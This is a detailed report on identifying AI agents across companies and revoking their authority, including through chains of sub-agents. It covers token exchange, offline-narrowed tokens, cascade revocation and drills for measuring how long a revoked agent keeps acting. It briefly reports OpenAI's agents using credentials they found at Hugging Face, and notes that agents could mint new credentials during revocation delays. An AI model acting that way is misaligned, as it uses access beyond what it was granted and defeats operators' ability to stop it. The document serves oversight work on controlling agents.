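Some proposals would give agents new identifiers. SpruceID, which develops digital credentials, wants each agent to have a lasting identifier tied to its organisation, short-lived permissions, and a record leading back to a responsible legal person. The *Comment on NIST NCCoE Concept Paper*, a submission signed only "Astral", supports decentralised identifiers alongside enterprise standards. The holder of a decentralised identifier can create it and prove control of it with a private key, without an account at a central provider.

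The best argument for such designs is that arrangements between pairs of companies don't scale. If 500 companies each bought from the same 500 suppliers, they would need 250,000 separate trust relationships, but only 1,000 registrations with one shared registry. An agent could then show a new supplier a credential from an issuer that both sides already accept.

But the registry's operator has to decide whom to admit and has to remove bad entries quickly, and an outage or break-in would affect everyone who relies on it. Decentralised identifiers avoid a central operator but prove only that the agent holds a key. The supplier still has to decide which issuers to trust on who will pay for the chairs.

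Self-made identifiers also weaken containment, because if the supplier blocks one, the agent can create another in a fraction of a second. Blocking works only if the supplier also demands a credential from an accountable issuer who can refuse to provide a second one. This favours OAuth and workload identity for companies with an existing relationship, because the company's identity provider already acts as that issuer. Advocates of new credentials are right that there is a gap when companies have no existing relationship, and a domain name alone doesn't close it.

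Individual Internet-Drafts by Singla, by Sharif and by Kiliram's group offer competing designs for agent identity. Anyone may submit such a draft, so the number of them shows only that people are interested in the problem. A supplier that builds for one design can't assume that its customers' agents will use it.

A government can settle some of these choices by setting rules. China has a national standard for agent interconnection, and such a scheme could establish which identifiers and registries are recognised within the country. A foreign supplier would still have to decide whether to rely on them and whether to honour a revocation in that country's registry.

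### One agent or fifty copies

Agent identity was a recurring theme at the IETF 127 meeting in San Francisco in November 2026. *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?* (Flanagan, 2026) reports that the OAuth and WIMSE groups held a joint session there on the assumptions behind OAuth client identifiers. Standards have not always distinguished clearly between a piece of software and one running copy of it.

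The supplier has the same difficulty as an operator who wants to stop only one copy of an agent. If 50 copies of the purchasing agent share one client identifier and one of them follows instructions hidden in an email, the supplier must block all 50 or none.

A supplier should therefore receive two identifiers, one for the software and one for the specific instance of it. The Cipher Brief's *AI Agents Need Accountability That Travels With Them* reports that Anthropic's security framework for agents calls for each instance to have a unique cryptographic identifier that lasts through its lifecycle and supports revocation. Sub-agents make identification harder, because a supplier may deal with one that the purchasing agent created a minute earlier.

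The meeting also included an exploratory session called Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT). Such sessions help the IETF judge whether a problem deserves a working group. These discussions were still going on in November, which suggests that the IETF has not yet settled even what an agent's identifier should refer to.

### Identifying the agent may identify its user

More detailed identification helps the supplier block the right agent, but it can also expose the person using it. Flanagan gives the example of a traveller whose agent looks for a flight that suits a medical condition, stays within a budget and gets her to a job interview without her employer finding out. Those instructions reveal far more about her than a list of the airline websites she visited would. If several services can recognise the same agent, they may be able to combine what each has learned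 about her.

The Cybersecurity Coalition and the Better Identity Coalition, two industry groups, want a verifiable link between people and their agents. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Cybersecurity, Better Identity Coalitions Submit Comments to NIST on Agentic AI* asks for guidance that makes this link auditable and lets people authorise specific tasks without exposing their main credentials. Such a link would help settle who is liable for an unwanted purchase, but it would also produce the kind of record that worries Flanagan.

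The two aims conflict less if different parties hold different information. Flanagan points out that a service can establish an agent's authority without knowing who granted it. The supplier could receive a random identifier, a spending limit and proof that an accountable issuer vouches for the agent. The issuer would keep the record linking the identifier to a person and disclose it only in a dispute. The issuer could still revoke the credential, and the supplier could still block it.

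OpenID Connect has a partial solution called a *pairwise identifier*, which gives the same person a different identifier at each service. It stops two suppliers from matching the manager's identifiers, but they can still match her email address if the identity provider includes it. Such matching hardly matters for office chairs, since the suppliers know who their customer is, but it matters a great deal for an agent that handles someone's medical appointments. Consumer services could therefore do harm by copying a design that suits companies.

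### What two companies can do now

Recognising agents from other organisations is *frontier* overall. Its foundations are more mature, because OAuth's token exchange is a finished standard and SPIFFE has a long record inside companies. But the supplier needs all four answers at once, and the specifications that would provide them across company boundaries are unfinished or leave some of them out.

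Experience is limited too. According to an opinion piece in The Cipher Brief, most enterprise agents still work inside controlled environments and don't move freely between companies. Okta's 14 ready-made integrations for Cross App Access are the nearest thing to evidence that different vendors' products can work together, but they all connect to one identity provider. A more convincing test would combine identity providers, agents and services from several vendors, suspend an agent partway through a task, and measure how long each service kept accepting it. NIST's planned demonstrations could include such a test.

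The company and its supplier don't have to wait for that. They can register the purchasing agent as a separate client with its own key, record its identifiers on both sides, and agree on a spending limit that the supplier enforces. The supplier can issue five-minute access tokens without refresh tokens. Each side can give the other a 24-hour phone number. This is crude, but it covers the reporting that the protocols leave out. If the company phones at 10:02 and the supplier blocks the client at 10:05, the agent can make about 90 more requests to the supplier, each within the agreed limit.

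## Revoking authority that an agent has passed to other agents

At 09:57 the purchasing agent created a sub-agent to compare prices in the company's contract archive. The operator revoked the purchasing agent's own tokens at 10:02. Whether that also stops the sub-agent depends on how the sub-agent got its authority.

The crudest way to pass on authority is to give the sub-agent a copy of the purchasing agent's bearer token. Any revocation that works on the original also works on the copy so, as with a shared API key, the operator can't cut off one agent without the other. Giving the sub-agent its own token, usually with narrower rights, solves that problem but makes the sub-agent's access harder to withdraw.

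### Exchanging one token for another

Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, in *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (RFC 8693), define a request in which a program trades one token for another at the issuer. For the sub-agent, it could work like this:

1. The sub-agent authenticates to the company's authorization server. It sends the purchasing agent's token as the *subject token*, which identifies the manager as the person it is working for, and its own token as the *actor token*.
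2. It names the archive as the target and asks for permission to read.
3. The server validates both tokens and applies its policy. The subject token may include a "may_act" field that states who is allowed to act for the manager.
4. The server issues a new token for the archive. An "act" field names the sub-agent as the current actor and can also list the purchasing agent as an earlier one.

If the request contains no actor token, the new token identifies only the manager, and the archive can't distinguish the sub-agent from her.

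Revoking the purchasing agent's token prevents further exchanges of it, because the server must reject an invalid subject token. It doesn't automatically revoke tokens that the server has already issued in exchange. Jones and colleagues describe the exchange as a one-time event that creates no "tight linkage" between the two tokens, and leave it to each deployment to pass on revocations. Unless the deployment does this, the sub-agent can keep using its token and may be able to exchange it for another.

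The new token can also outlast the old one. In one of the standard's examples, the server accepts a token with just under ten minutes left and issues one that lasts an hour. The server may also add a refresh token, although this is expected only when a program needs access after the original credential has lapsed. A sub-agent with a refresh token could keep working long after the operator has cut off the purchasing agent.

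The archive might see the purchasing agent's name in the new token and learn separately that the company has suspended that agent. But under the standard, services are to base access decisions only on the token's top-level fields and the current actor, and to treat earlier actors as informational only. Read literally, this rule prevents the archive from refusing the sub-agent because its parent is suspended.

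*Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) notes that the standard has no interoperable rules for preserving and validating the chain of actors over several exchanges, and proposes six profiles for doing so. Some of them hide part of the chain, which protects privacy, but a service that sees only the current actor can't check the others. *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026) addresses a related problem, that there is no consistent way to represent actors in different kinds of token. Both documents are individual drafts.

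### Transaction Tokens inside one company

One request from the sub-agent may set off a series of calls between the archive's internal systems, such as search and storage. *Transaction Tokens* (Tulshibagwale, Fletcher and Kasselman, 2026) proposes that the entry point exchange the caller's access token for a Transaction Token, a short-lived signed token describing this one transaction. Each system then passes it unchanged to the next system it calls.

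The receiving systems have to check the Transaction Token's signature, expiry time and intended domain. None of these checks would detect that the company has revoked the access token behind the transaction. The internal systems also can't use that access token to query the issuer, because the draft forbids including it in the Transaction Token, where a thief could extract it.

The service that issues Transaction Tokens is better placed to check whether the access token is still valid, but the draft makes this check optional. If the company requires the check, the revocation at 10:02 blocks new transactions, and those already under way normally end within minutes.

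Replacing tokens can extend that time. A Transaction Token may remain valid after the access token it came from expires, and the issuing service may replace it with one that expires even later. With two-minute tokens and at most three replacements, a transaction could run for eight minutes after the revocation. Tulshibagwale and colleagues recommend limiting replacements but don't require it.

*Transaction Tokens For Agents* (Raut, 2026) proposes issuing a replacement token each time work passes from one agent to another. As a safeguard, the issuing service could check at each handover that the earlier agents are still active.

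### Narrowing a token without contacting the issuer

Some token formats let an agent create a more restricted token for a sub-agent by itself. The best-known are Macaroons and Biscuits, which *Vouchsafe* (2026) describes briefly. Macaroons use HMAC, a function that turns a secret key and a message into a short code. Nobody can produce the code without the key or work backwards from the code to the key. Suppose the issuer and the archive share a key *K*:

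1. The issuer creates an identifier, *id*, and computes *s*₀ = HMAC(*K*, *id*). It gives both values to the purchasing agent.
2. The purchasing agent adds the condition "read only" and computes *s*₁ = HMAC(*s*₀, "read only"). It gives the sub-agent *id*, the condition and *s*₁, but not *s*₀.
3. The sub-agent can add further conditions in the same way before passing the token on.
4. The archive repeats the calculation from *K*. It accepts the request if the final code matches and the request meets every condition.

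The sub-agent can't remove "read only", because it would need *s*₀ to produce a valid code without that condition. Biscuits achieve a similar result with a series of signed blocks. A service can check them with a public key, so it doesn't have to share a secret with the issuer.

This is fast and works without a connection to the issuer, but it can leave the issuer unaware that the sub-agent exists. South calls revocation in such systems "largely unsolved" in the OpenID Foundation's October 2025 paper. If a user revokes the first agent's access, there is no clear and immediate mechanism for passing that decision down a chain of tokens that agents have already narrowed and handed on.

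Revoking the purchasing agent's token does not stop the sub-agent, because the archive's decision depends only on the request, the token, the key and the time, and the revocation changes none of these. To stop the sub-agent, the company has to change the key (which disables every other token made with it), wait for the token to expire, or give the archive some other information to check.

South looks to shared security events for that information, and to OpenID Provider Commands, an emerging protocol that lets an identity provider order a service to end an account's session. Both could work well for services the company knows about. But when agents pass tokens on offline, the company has no record of where they went, so it doesn't know which services to notify.

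Services that fetch a status list avoid this difficulty. A narrowed Macaroon still contains the original *id*, so if the archive checks that identifier's status, one revocation stops every narrowed copy, including copies the issuer never saw. The company should therefore give each agent a separate original token, because revoking a token issued to the manager would stop every agent that holds a narrowed copy of it.

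A Macaroon can also require its holder to get fresh confirmation from a third party. If the company issued confirmations that lasted one minute, the sub-agent could make at most 30 calls after the company stopped issuing them. *CAPMAS* (2026), which applies Macaroons to multi-agent systems, objects that fetching confirmations adds network delays and undermines the main benefit of narrowing tokens offline. A year after South's paper, Subramanian and Sengupta's *Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens for coordinating distributed AI agents* (2026) still described revocation as "extremely hard or even impossible" for tokens that services check purely offline. They think an online check is usually worth the delay.

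### Capping the child's expiry

A simple precaution is to prevent a child token from outliving its parent. *Agent Credential Attestation Protocol (ACAP)* (Yakung, 2026), an individual draft, sets the child's expiry to the requested time or the parent's expiry, whichever is earlier. Yakung claims that revoking the parent then "effectively expires all descendants", even if no service looks up revocations.

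Revoking a token doesn't change the expiry time written into it or its children, so that claim is wrong. Suppose the purchasing agent's archive token expires at 10:37. At 09:57, the sub-agent asks for a 60-minute token, but the cap limits it to the 40 minutes left on the parent. The operator revokes the parent at 10:02. If the archive doesn't check whether a token's ancestors have been revoked, the sub-agent can keep working for another 35 minutes and make 1,050 calls at 30 a minute.

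Without the cap, it would have 55 minutes, or 1,650 calls. The cap also applies to later generations, so any token descended from the sub-agent's will expire by 10:37. Without the cap, each descendant could exchange its token for a newer one just before expiry and extend the chain indefinitely. Capping is therefore worth doing, but it only stops child tokens from lasting past the parent's original expiry time.

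### Checking every ancestor

Subramanian and Sengupta suggest that each token include a reference to its parent and that the service follow these references upwards. The archive would then refuse the sub-agent because the parent token is no longer valid. An operator could stop a whole branch by revoking the token at its top, without knowing what is below it.

Longer delegation chains take longer to check. Yakung's draft allows ten delegations by default, so a chain can contain 11 tokens. If a service queried the issuer about each token on every call, an agent making 30 calls a minute would cause 330 queries a minute. Caching would reduce this, but services would notice revocations later. Each token contains the identifiers of all its ancestors, so a service could check them in parallel, but the draft's verification procedure looks up only the token's own identifier.

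Ancestor checks are harder between companies. A supplier needs to know who issued each ancestor token and where to check its status. If the supplier has no right to query that issuer, introspection returns "false" and the supplier could refuse valid agents. Status lists avoid this problem if every token in the chain contains the address of its status list and its index in that list.

Subramanian and Sengupta also consider a *cryptographic accumulator*, a compact published value that a service can use to check that each token in the chain is still valid. They warn that the cryptography is complex to manage. Services would also need a recent copy of the accumulator, as they do with a status list.

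### Revoking all descendants together

In *cascade revocation*, the issuer records which tokens descend from which, and revokes a token together with all its descendants. Yakung's version finds the descendants by searching the stored credentials for any whose ancestor list includes the revoked token. The archive then needs to check only the sub-agent's own token, which the issuer has already marked as revoked.

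This works only for tokens that the issuer recorded, so it misses those narrowed offline or obtained from another issuer. The new records also have no effect unless the archive checks for revocation.

An agent may also be able to get a new child token after the cascade has finished. Before issuing a child token, Yakung's issuer checks the parent's signature, algorithm, expiry, scope and depth. The listed steps include checking whether the parent has been revoked only when a request has been waiting for human approval. An issuer that follows only those steps could therefore give the purchasing agent a new child token at 10:03, after the cascade. The new token's identifier would not be among the revoked ones, so the archive would accept the token until 10:37. The issuer can prevent this by suspending the purchasing agent before starting the cascade and checking that no ancestor has been revoked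 whenever it issues a child token.

A sub-agent can also have more than one parent. Suppose the price-comparison agent works for both the purchasing agent and a travel agent. Revoking all the purchasing agent's descendants could also interrupt the travel agent's work. *VERA* (2026) proposes revoking a single link in the delegation graph. According to the survey *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026), VERA would let the shared agent keep its access while at least one independent path of authorization remains.

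That suits routine changes, such as the end of a project. But if the purchasing agent may have passed malicious instructions to the sub-agent, the sub-agent may be unsafe even though it still has valid authority through the travel agent. The operator should then suspend the sub-agent itself and accept the interruption.

### Frequent renewal and limited uses

Subramanian and Sengupta also suggest tokens that last about five minutes and that agents must keep renewing. The sub-agent could then make at most 150 calls after the operator revoked the purchasing agent's access, provided that the issuer also refused to renew the sub-agent's token. If the issuer checks only the sub-agent's own standing, it will keep renewing that token after the purchasing agent has lost access.

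South also recommends limiting the number of operations a credential allows, which restricts how much a fast agent can do before its token expires. An agent making 30 calls a minute would use up a 20-use token in 40 seconds. The token still needs an expiry time to limit how long a forgotten agent can act, because an idle sub-agent could save its 20 uses until 10:36.

Even 20 uses can be expensive if the token allows purchases, because 20 orders at the company's limit of 5,000 would cost 100,000.

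If three services accept a sub-agent's 20-use token and each keeps its own count, the sub-agent gets 60 uses. A shared counter prevents this, but every service then has to contact it on every call, and could check for revocation in the same request. Issuing a separate token for each service, with seven, seven and six uses, keeps the total at 20 without a shared counter, but the sub-agent can't move unused calls from one service to another.

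Even a shared counter can fail if two services read it at the same moment, find one use left and both accept a call. The survey notes that Bounded Agents, a proposal with shared budgets, assumes that the system makes its decisions one at a time. Tulshibagwale and colleagues acknowledge a similar problem with single-use tokens, because separate copies of one service may not share a record of the tokens they have received.

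The table applies the remedies to the sub-agent, with the parent revoked at 10:02 and 30 calls a minute.

| Arrangement | Longest time after 10:02 | Most calls | What the service needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60-minute child token, no remedy | 55 minutes | 1,650 | Signature and expiry |
| Expiry capped at the parent's | 35 minutes | 1,050 | Signature and expiry |
| Ancestor check, answers kept for one minute | 1 minute | 30 | Every ancestor's identifier and status |
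| Cascade, answers kept for one minute | 1 minute | 30 | The child's own status |
| Five-minute tokens, renewal refused | 5 minutes | 150 | Signature and expiry |
| Capped expiry and 20 uses, shared counter | 35 minutes | 20 | Access to the counter |
| Capped expiry and 20 uses, three separate counters | 35 minutes | 60 | Its own counter |

The cascade figure assumes that the issuer finishes marking the descendants immediately.

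### What companies can use today

Token exchange is *emerging* for agents that create sub-agents. RFC 8693 is a finished standard, and Okta's Cross App Access builds on it, but the RFC leaves each deployment to decide how to revoke the exchanged tokens. Transaction Tokens are *emerging* at best. The working group has reached consensus on version 11 (30 July 2026), and in August the draft was awaiting the write-up that precedes submission to the IESG. Raut's extension for agents is an individual draft.

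Macaroons, which date from 2014, and Biscuits are working token formats. Their use for narrowing permissions is more mature than any method of revoking the narrowed tokens. CAPMAS, VERA and Bounded Agents are research proposals, and Yakung's protocol is an individual draft.

*Agent Identity Protocol (AIP)* (Singla, 2026), another individual draft, combines several of the remedies. A child agent can't have more rights than its parent, and services must check revocation live for sensitive operations. For less sensitive ones, they may rely on a list that the registry updates every 15 minutes. This is a sensible division, but services would have to adopt a new identity system.

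Revoking authority throughout a delegation chain is *frontier*. There are competing proposals, but none has a track record of stopping chains of agents that span several companies' services.

Inside one company, an operator can avoid much of the difficulty by forbidding agents to delegate authority offline. Every sub-agent would instead get its own five-minute tokens from the company's issuer, without refresh tokens. The issuer would record each token's parent and refuse to issue or renew a token if any ancestor had been suspended. If the purchasing agent were suspended at 10:02, all the tokens below it would expire by 10:07, however many generations there were.

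Another option is to keep credentials away from the agents. The survey describes MiniScope, a design in which an intermediary makes requests for an agent without showing the agent any reusable credential. A company could send all its sub-agents' calls through such a gateway and block them there, even if the services being called never check for revocation. The gateway would have to be reliable, because all the agents stop when it fails. The agents must also have no other credentials, since a sub-agent that obtained its own token from the supplier could bypass the gateway.

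## Testing whether the agent has stopped

The purchasing agent could still be sending mail at 10:05, even if the operator's screens show that every step has succeeded. The issuer has returned a 200 for each revocation request and the mail provider has returned a 202 for the security event, but neither code comes from the server that accepts or rejects the agent's next message.

Liu and colleagues studied this gap in systems that use *tool gateways*. A tool gateway sits between an agent and a tool, such as a database, and allows or refuses each call. It keeps its own copy of the agent's permissions, and that copy can go out of date.

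### Six stages of a revocation

Liu and colleagues divide a revocation into six stages, C0 to C5. The last column shows how they apply to a mail provider with one event receiver and several gateways.

| Stage | What has happened | Evidence in the running example |
|---|---|---|
| C0 | The issuer has recorded the revocation | The company's console lists the agent's tokens as revoked |
| C1 | The sender has queued a signed event | The event is in the outgoing queue |
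| C2 | The receiver has acknowledged delivery | The company gets a 202 |
| C3 | The receiver has checked and stored the event | The mail provider finds the event in its database |
| C4 | Every gateway has stored an instruction to refuse the agent | The mail provider has a receipt from each gateway |
| C5 | Nothing the agent attempted has taken effect during a set period | The mailbox contains no new messages from the agent |

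They call a revocation complete only if the issuer has recorded it (C0), every listed gateway enforces it (C4) and no further effect occurs (C5). The stages in between help an engineer find where a revocation got stuck.

C4 and C5 need separate evidence. A gateway could confirm the instruction but keep accepting calls because of a bug. An empty outbox isn't enough evidence either, because the agent may have had nothing to send.

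### Why a stored event proves nothing about the gateways

Liu and colleagues show that evidence ending at C3 cannot establish that a revocation is complete. Two revocations can look identical up to that point, with the issuer recording both and the receiver acknowledging and storing both events. In the first case, the receiver then informs all its gateways, and they refuse every call. In the second, the connection to one gateway fails, and that gateway lets a call through.

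A monitor that receives only C0 to C3 has the same information in both cases, so it must give the same answer. Reporting completion would be wrong in the second case, and not reporting it would leave completion unconfirmed in the first. Better software can't solve this, because the monitor needs more information. It needs either evidence from the gateways and the affected systems or a guarantee about how the gateways behave, for example that they refuse all calls when they stop receiving updates.

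The researchers also compared three rules for declaring completion on eight test cases, only one of which was a genuine completion. Stopping at C3 gave a false completion in all seven of the others, stopping at C4 did so in five, and the full rule made no errors. The researchers built these cases to expose such errors, so the result confirms the logic but doesn't show how often a real monitor would be wrong.

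### The experiment with 16 hosts

The main experiment ran on 16 cloud machines. The identity server Keycloak sent revocation events to two receivers, A and B, which each handled four of the eight tool gateways. The gateways sat in front of a file service and a database.

Each test consisted of 225 calls, 113 through receiver A's gateways and 112 through receiver B's. A call that got through created either a file or a database row. The researchers counted these directly in the file service and the database instead of relying on the gateways' replies.

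They ran the test in three phases:

1. **Normal delivery.** Keycloak ended a session, both receivers informed their gateways, and the researchers made the 225 calls.
2. **Fault.** A network rule stopped receiver B from contacting its four gateways. It could still receive events from Keycloak, and the agent's calls could still reach the gateways.
3. **Recovery.** The researchers removed the rule, waited for receiver B to inform its gateways, and made the calls again.

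They repeated these phases 30 times, alternating the order of the first two, and then ran the whole experiment again on a second set of 16 machines.

Under normal delivery, the gateways refused every call. In every fault phase, 112 of the 225 calls (49.78%) took effect, although receiver B had acknowledged and stored the event. That came to 3,360 unauthorised files and rows in each run of the experiment. After recovery, the gateways again refused every call.

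The test layout determined the 49.78% in advance, because receiver B's gateways handled 112 of the 225 calls. If receiver B had lost contact with only one gateway, about 12% of the calls would have taken effect. The figure therefore doesn't estimate how often revocation fails in production. Nor does getting the same result in every run, since the researchers caused the fault each time. The experiment does show that the sender would not have detected the failure, because its records for receiver B were the same whether the four gateways were refusing the agent's calls or carrying them out.

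The setup was also narrow. All the machines were in one cloud region, and the researchers wrote the gateways, the receivers and the software that translated Keycloak's events into agent permissions.

### A live agent and other software

The 225 calls came from a fixed list, whereas a real agent reacts to what happens. Liu and colleagues therefore ran an unmodified agent from MCPMark, a benchmark for agents that use tools. The agent used gpt-4.1-mini, a small model from 2025, and worked on ten file and database tasks. The researchers revoked its access just after its first tool call and repeated each task twice under each condition.

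| | Normal delivery | Gateways not informed |
|---|---|---|
| Runs | 20 | 20 |
| Runs with calls after revocation | 17 | 18 |
| Calls after revocation | 31 | 344 |
| Calls allowed | 0 | 344 |
| Changes to files or data | 0 | 145 |

With normal delivery, in each run that continued, the agent made about two more calls, was refused and gave up. When the gateways hadn't been notified, it made about 19 more calls and carried on with its task. Fewer than half of those calls changed anything, which is a reason to count effects separately from accepted calls.

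The agent was not very capable. It completed its task in only 4 of the 60 runs, although 20 of the runs involved no revocation. A more persistent agent might look for another way in after a refusal, as OpenAI's agents did when they used credentials they had found at Hugging Face.

The researchers also replaced their own gateways with Open Policy Agent (OPA), a widely used program for making access decisions, and caused the fault with a different tool. One machine ran two copies of OPA, one for files and one for the database. When only the file copy missed the update, all 112 file calls took effect, while the database copy refused all 113 database calls. The problem therefore isn't specific to their gateway code.

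### Two hypotheses that failed

Liu and colleagues also report two ideas that didn't work as they had hoped.

The first was to add a second route for news of revocations, so that gateways could also get it from one another and from a shared log. In a simulation with 1,000 gateways, the researchers cut some off from direct updates and set a limit of 8.1 messages per gateway.

| Gateways cut off | Method | Late calls per gateway | Messages per gateway |
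|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | Direct updates plus second route | 0.9 | 8.0 |
| 20% | Regular checks of a log | 50.5 | 6.0 |
| 50% | Direct updates plus second route | 1.7 | 9.5 |
| 50% | Regular checks of a log | 50.5 | 6.0 |

The second route exceeded the limit the researchers had chosen when half the gateways were cut off, so it failed by their standard. But an operator with a dangerous agent might gladly accept 3.5 more messages per gateway to avoid 49 late calls.

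The second idea was to give priority to riskier permissions. The researchers expected this to reduce harm by at least 30% compared with treating all permissions alike. On 204 recorded task runs, both of their measures got worse instead. The differences were small and uncertain, so the study doesn't show that prioritising by risk is harmful, but it gives operators no evidence for doing it.

### Google's deleted keys

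The closest thing to a published drill on a production service is a test of ordinary API keys. *Google API keys keep working after you delete them* (Leon, 2026) describes ten trials by the security company Aikido. In each, the testers created a Google API key, deleted it, and kept sending three to five requests a second until none had succeeded for several minutes.

The deleted keys kept working for between about 8 and 23 minutes, with a median of about 16. At 30 calls a minute, an agent could make 690 calls in 23 minutes. Google told users when they deleted a key that it could no longer make requests, and the console gave them no way to check.

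Access also didn't end all at once. A minute after deletion, 79% of requests still succeeded in one trial and 5% in another. In a further test with machines in three regions, the typical success rate was about 49% from the United States and Europe but 22% from Asia. Leon couldn't determine the reason from outside.

The delay depended on the type of credential. Google's newer keys for its Gemini models stopped working after about a minute, and service account keys after about five seconds. Google first declined to treat the delay as a security problem, then reopened the report on 22 May 2026 as a highest-priority bug, so the delay may have changed since.

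Published timings are much shorter for systems built specifically to control agents, but they come from prototypes. *Sovereign Execution Broker* (2026) tests a program that approves agents' actions and checks for revocations every five seconds. The longest delay was 5.2 seconds and the average was 2.6. In all 1,000 test cases where the program was cut off from revocation updates, it refused to act once its stored information had expired. An operator would want every service to do this, but the test covered one program in one laboratory setup.

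### A drill for the purchasing agent

The company can measure its own exposure window before it has an emergency. A simple script can stand in for the agent, because a service treats a token the same way whoever sends it. The drill could run like this:

1. **List the services.** Write down every service and credential the purchasing agent uses, including those of its sub-agents. Fix the list before starting, so that nobody can drop an awkward service later.
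2. **Prepare test credentials.** Register a test agent with the same kinds of credentials and the same lifetimes. The supplier and other outside parties have to agree to the drill.
3. **Choose harmless calls that leave a trace.** The test agent could save a draft email, add a zero-value entry to a test account, order a dummy item that the supplier will discard, and open a dummy contract in the archive. Number each call.
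4. **Check that the calls work.** A refusal after revocation means little if the service would have refused the call anyway.
5. **Revoke.** Note when somebody decides to cut the agent off, and have the person on duty do it as in an emergency.
6. **Keep calling.** Try each service every two seconds with the old credentials, and try to obtain new ones.
7. **Check the affected systems.** Look for the numbered calls in the mailbox, the accounts, the supplier's order list and the archive's access log.
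8. **Record the exposure window.** Use the last call that any service accepted as its end point.
9. **Repeat with one service cut off from updates.** Block its event stream or its status list downloads, and leave the agent's own connection open.

Step 5 tests people as well as software. The kill switch in Okta for AI Agents is manual, according to an Okta support article. An administrator has to disable the agent's record, the linked application and the associated authorization server. Even then, existing tokens work until they expire unless the administrator revokes them separately. Someone who has never practised this could easily stop after disabling the agent's record.

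Other products let the operator choose how much to stop. According to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026), MuleSoft's Agent Kill Switch can halt one request, a session, an agent or a whole company account. The drill should use the setting the company would choose in an emergency and confirm that the manager's phone and the payroll script still work afterwards.

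The calls in step 6 have to continue after the first refusal. Suppose a service has many servers and 5% of requests still reach one that accepts the old token. A single test call would then have a 95% chance of being refused, and the operator would wrongly conclude that access had ended. If the calls are independent, the chance that *n* calls are all refused is 0.95ⁿ, which falls below 5% at 59 calls. At one call every two seconds, that takes about two minutes. Running the script from more than one region would help too.

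The test should include an attempt to obtain new credentials because even a short delay in revocation can let an agent make its access permanent. Leon mentions an earlier finding by Eduard Agavriloae that deleted Amazon Web Services (AWS) keys kept working for about four seconds, during which they could be used to create new credentials.

Step 7 guards against misleading replies. The supplier's server might accept an order but fail to confirm it, and the script would then record an error. The numbers also make the logs easier to read. Google's console, for example, put rejected requests from all deleted keys under one label, so an investigator couldn't tell which key each request had used.

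With the settings used for the purchasing agent so far, a drill that starts at 10:00 and revokes access at 10:02 might give these results:

| Service | How it learns of the revocation | Last accepted call | Last accepted call if updates are blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accounting | Asks the issuer, keeps answers for a minute | 10:03 | 10:03 if it refuses when the issuer is silent; otherwise possibly until the connection returns |
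| Supplier | Downloads a status list | 10:29 | 11:00, when its old list expires |
| Archive | Waits for the sub-agent's token to expire | 10:37 | 10:37 |
| Mail | Waits for the token to expire | 10:40 | 10:40 |

The exposure window is 40 minutes in the normal drill and an hour if the supplier can't download a new list. Shortening only the mail tokens to five minutes would reduce the normal window by just three minutes, because the archive would still accept the sub-agent until 10:37. To reduce it further, the company would also have to shorten the archive's tokens, and the supplier's status list would then be the main delay.

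A single drill can understate the delay. A tester who ran only one trial with Google's keys might have measured 8 minutes and not learned that the delay could reach 23. The company should therefore plan for the longest delay its settings permit, and use the drill to check that the services follow those settings.

Some services won't provide the records needed for step 7. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) proposes a third verdict, "indeterminate", for cases where evidence is missing. The drill report should use it too. If the supplier won't say whether it received the dummy order, its result is indeterminate, even if the script recorded only refusals.

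### What a passed drill does not cover

A drill covers only the credentials and services on the list, and only while the test runs. It will miss a password that the agent found elsewhere or a service added too recently to be listed. Comparing the list with the agent's network traffic before the drill would catch some omissions.

Decoys can help with credentials the operator doesn't know about. *Optional Traps* (2026) describes a test of a fake login service on Google Cloud whose alarm triggered token revocation. When a test attacker tried to log in, the system revoked the attacker's valid token and refused it within 303 milliseconds of the start of the attempt. A legitimate client completed all 100 of its requests. The paper stresses that these are single observations. A decoy catches only an agent that tries to use it.

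Failed test calls don't show that actions already under way have stopped. Suppose that at 09:59 the purchasing agent placed an order for the supplier to process at noon. If the supplier checks the agent's credential when it receives the order but not when it ships the goods, the revocation at 10:02 won't stop the order, and the chairs will arrive even if every test call after 10:29 fails.

Zhu and Wang reproduced this in a test program with simulated services. They cancelled the task in two runs and withdrew the underlying authority at its source in a third. In all three, an action that the agent had scheduled earlier was still accepted. In two further runs, they added a check at the point where the action takes effect, and the action was rejected both times. The company can add this case to its drill by scheduling a harmless action for ten minutes after the revocation and checking whether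 it happens.

Stopping the agent's own program doesn't reliably stop its actions either. In *Stop Means Stop*, Khan (2026) tested six common frameworks for building agents, including LangGraph, CrewAI and OpenAI's Agents SDK. In at least one configuration of each, a tool's action took effect after the framework had reported the run cancelled, often because the tool was running in a separate thread that the cancellation didn't reach. Khan used minimal programs without a language model, so the tests show that the fault exists but not how often it occurs. Public bug reports confirm that users have encountered it.

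An agent can also leave instructions behind. *Revoked but Still Authoritative* (2026) examines agents that share a memory, where a withdrawn policy can keep influencing them. In 62 runs, a first agent acted unsafely on such a policy and noted its decision in a journal. A second agent, asked an ordinary question, repeated the unsafe action in 42 of those runs, and in 13 when a filter removed withdrawn material before it read the memory. The second agent's credentials could be valid in such a case, so a credential drill would not reveal the problem. After cutting off the purchasing agent, the company should check what that agent wrote for other agents to read.

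### How much practice anyone has

Evidence on whether revocation stops agents is limited. The most careful experiment, by Liu and colleagues, used a fault they created themselves. Leon's measurements come from a production service but involve API keys and a script. The other timings come from single prototypes. No company appears to have published a drill in which it cut off a working agent's access to services run by several other organisations.

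Testing whether an agent has stopped is *frontier* because, although an operator can run the drill with ordinary tools, services have no common way to confirm that they now refuse the agent. Liu and colleagues point out that even the optional completion notice in the Global Token Revocation proposal covers only the issuer's work, which ends long before C4.

Issuers of web certificates are further ahead with planning. In July 2025 the CA/Browser Forum, where certificate authorities and browser makers agree on rules, voted to require every authority to keep a mass revocation plan and test it each year (CA/Browser Forum's *Ballot SC-089* (2025)). Mozilla's *CA/Mass Revocation Events* lists what such a plan should contain, including criteria for activating it, current contact details, assigned roles and a target time for each phase. An independent assessor has to review the plan. A company could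 use most of that list to plan how to revoke its agents' access.

These tests don't measure an exposure window, though. Authorities may test with discussions, simulations or separate test systems, and Mozilla's *CA/Responding To An Incident* specifies that the tests don't involve revoking active certificates. That caution makes sense when a mistake could take thousands of websites offline. Authorities also don't have to publish their plans.

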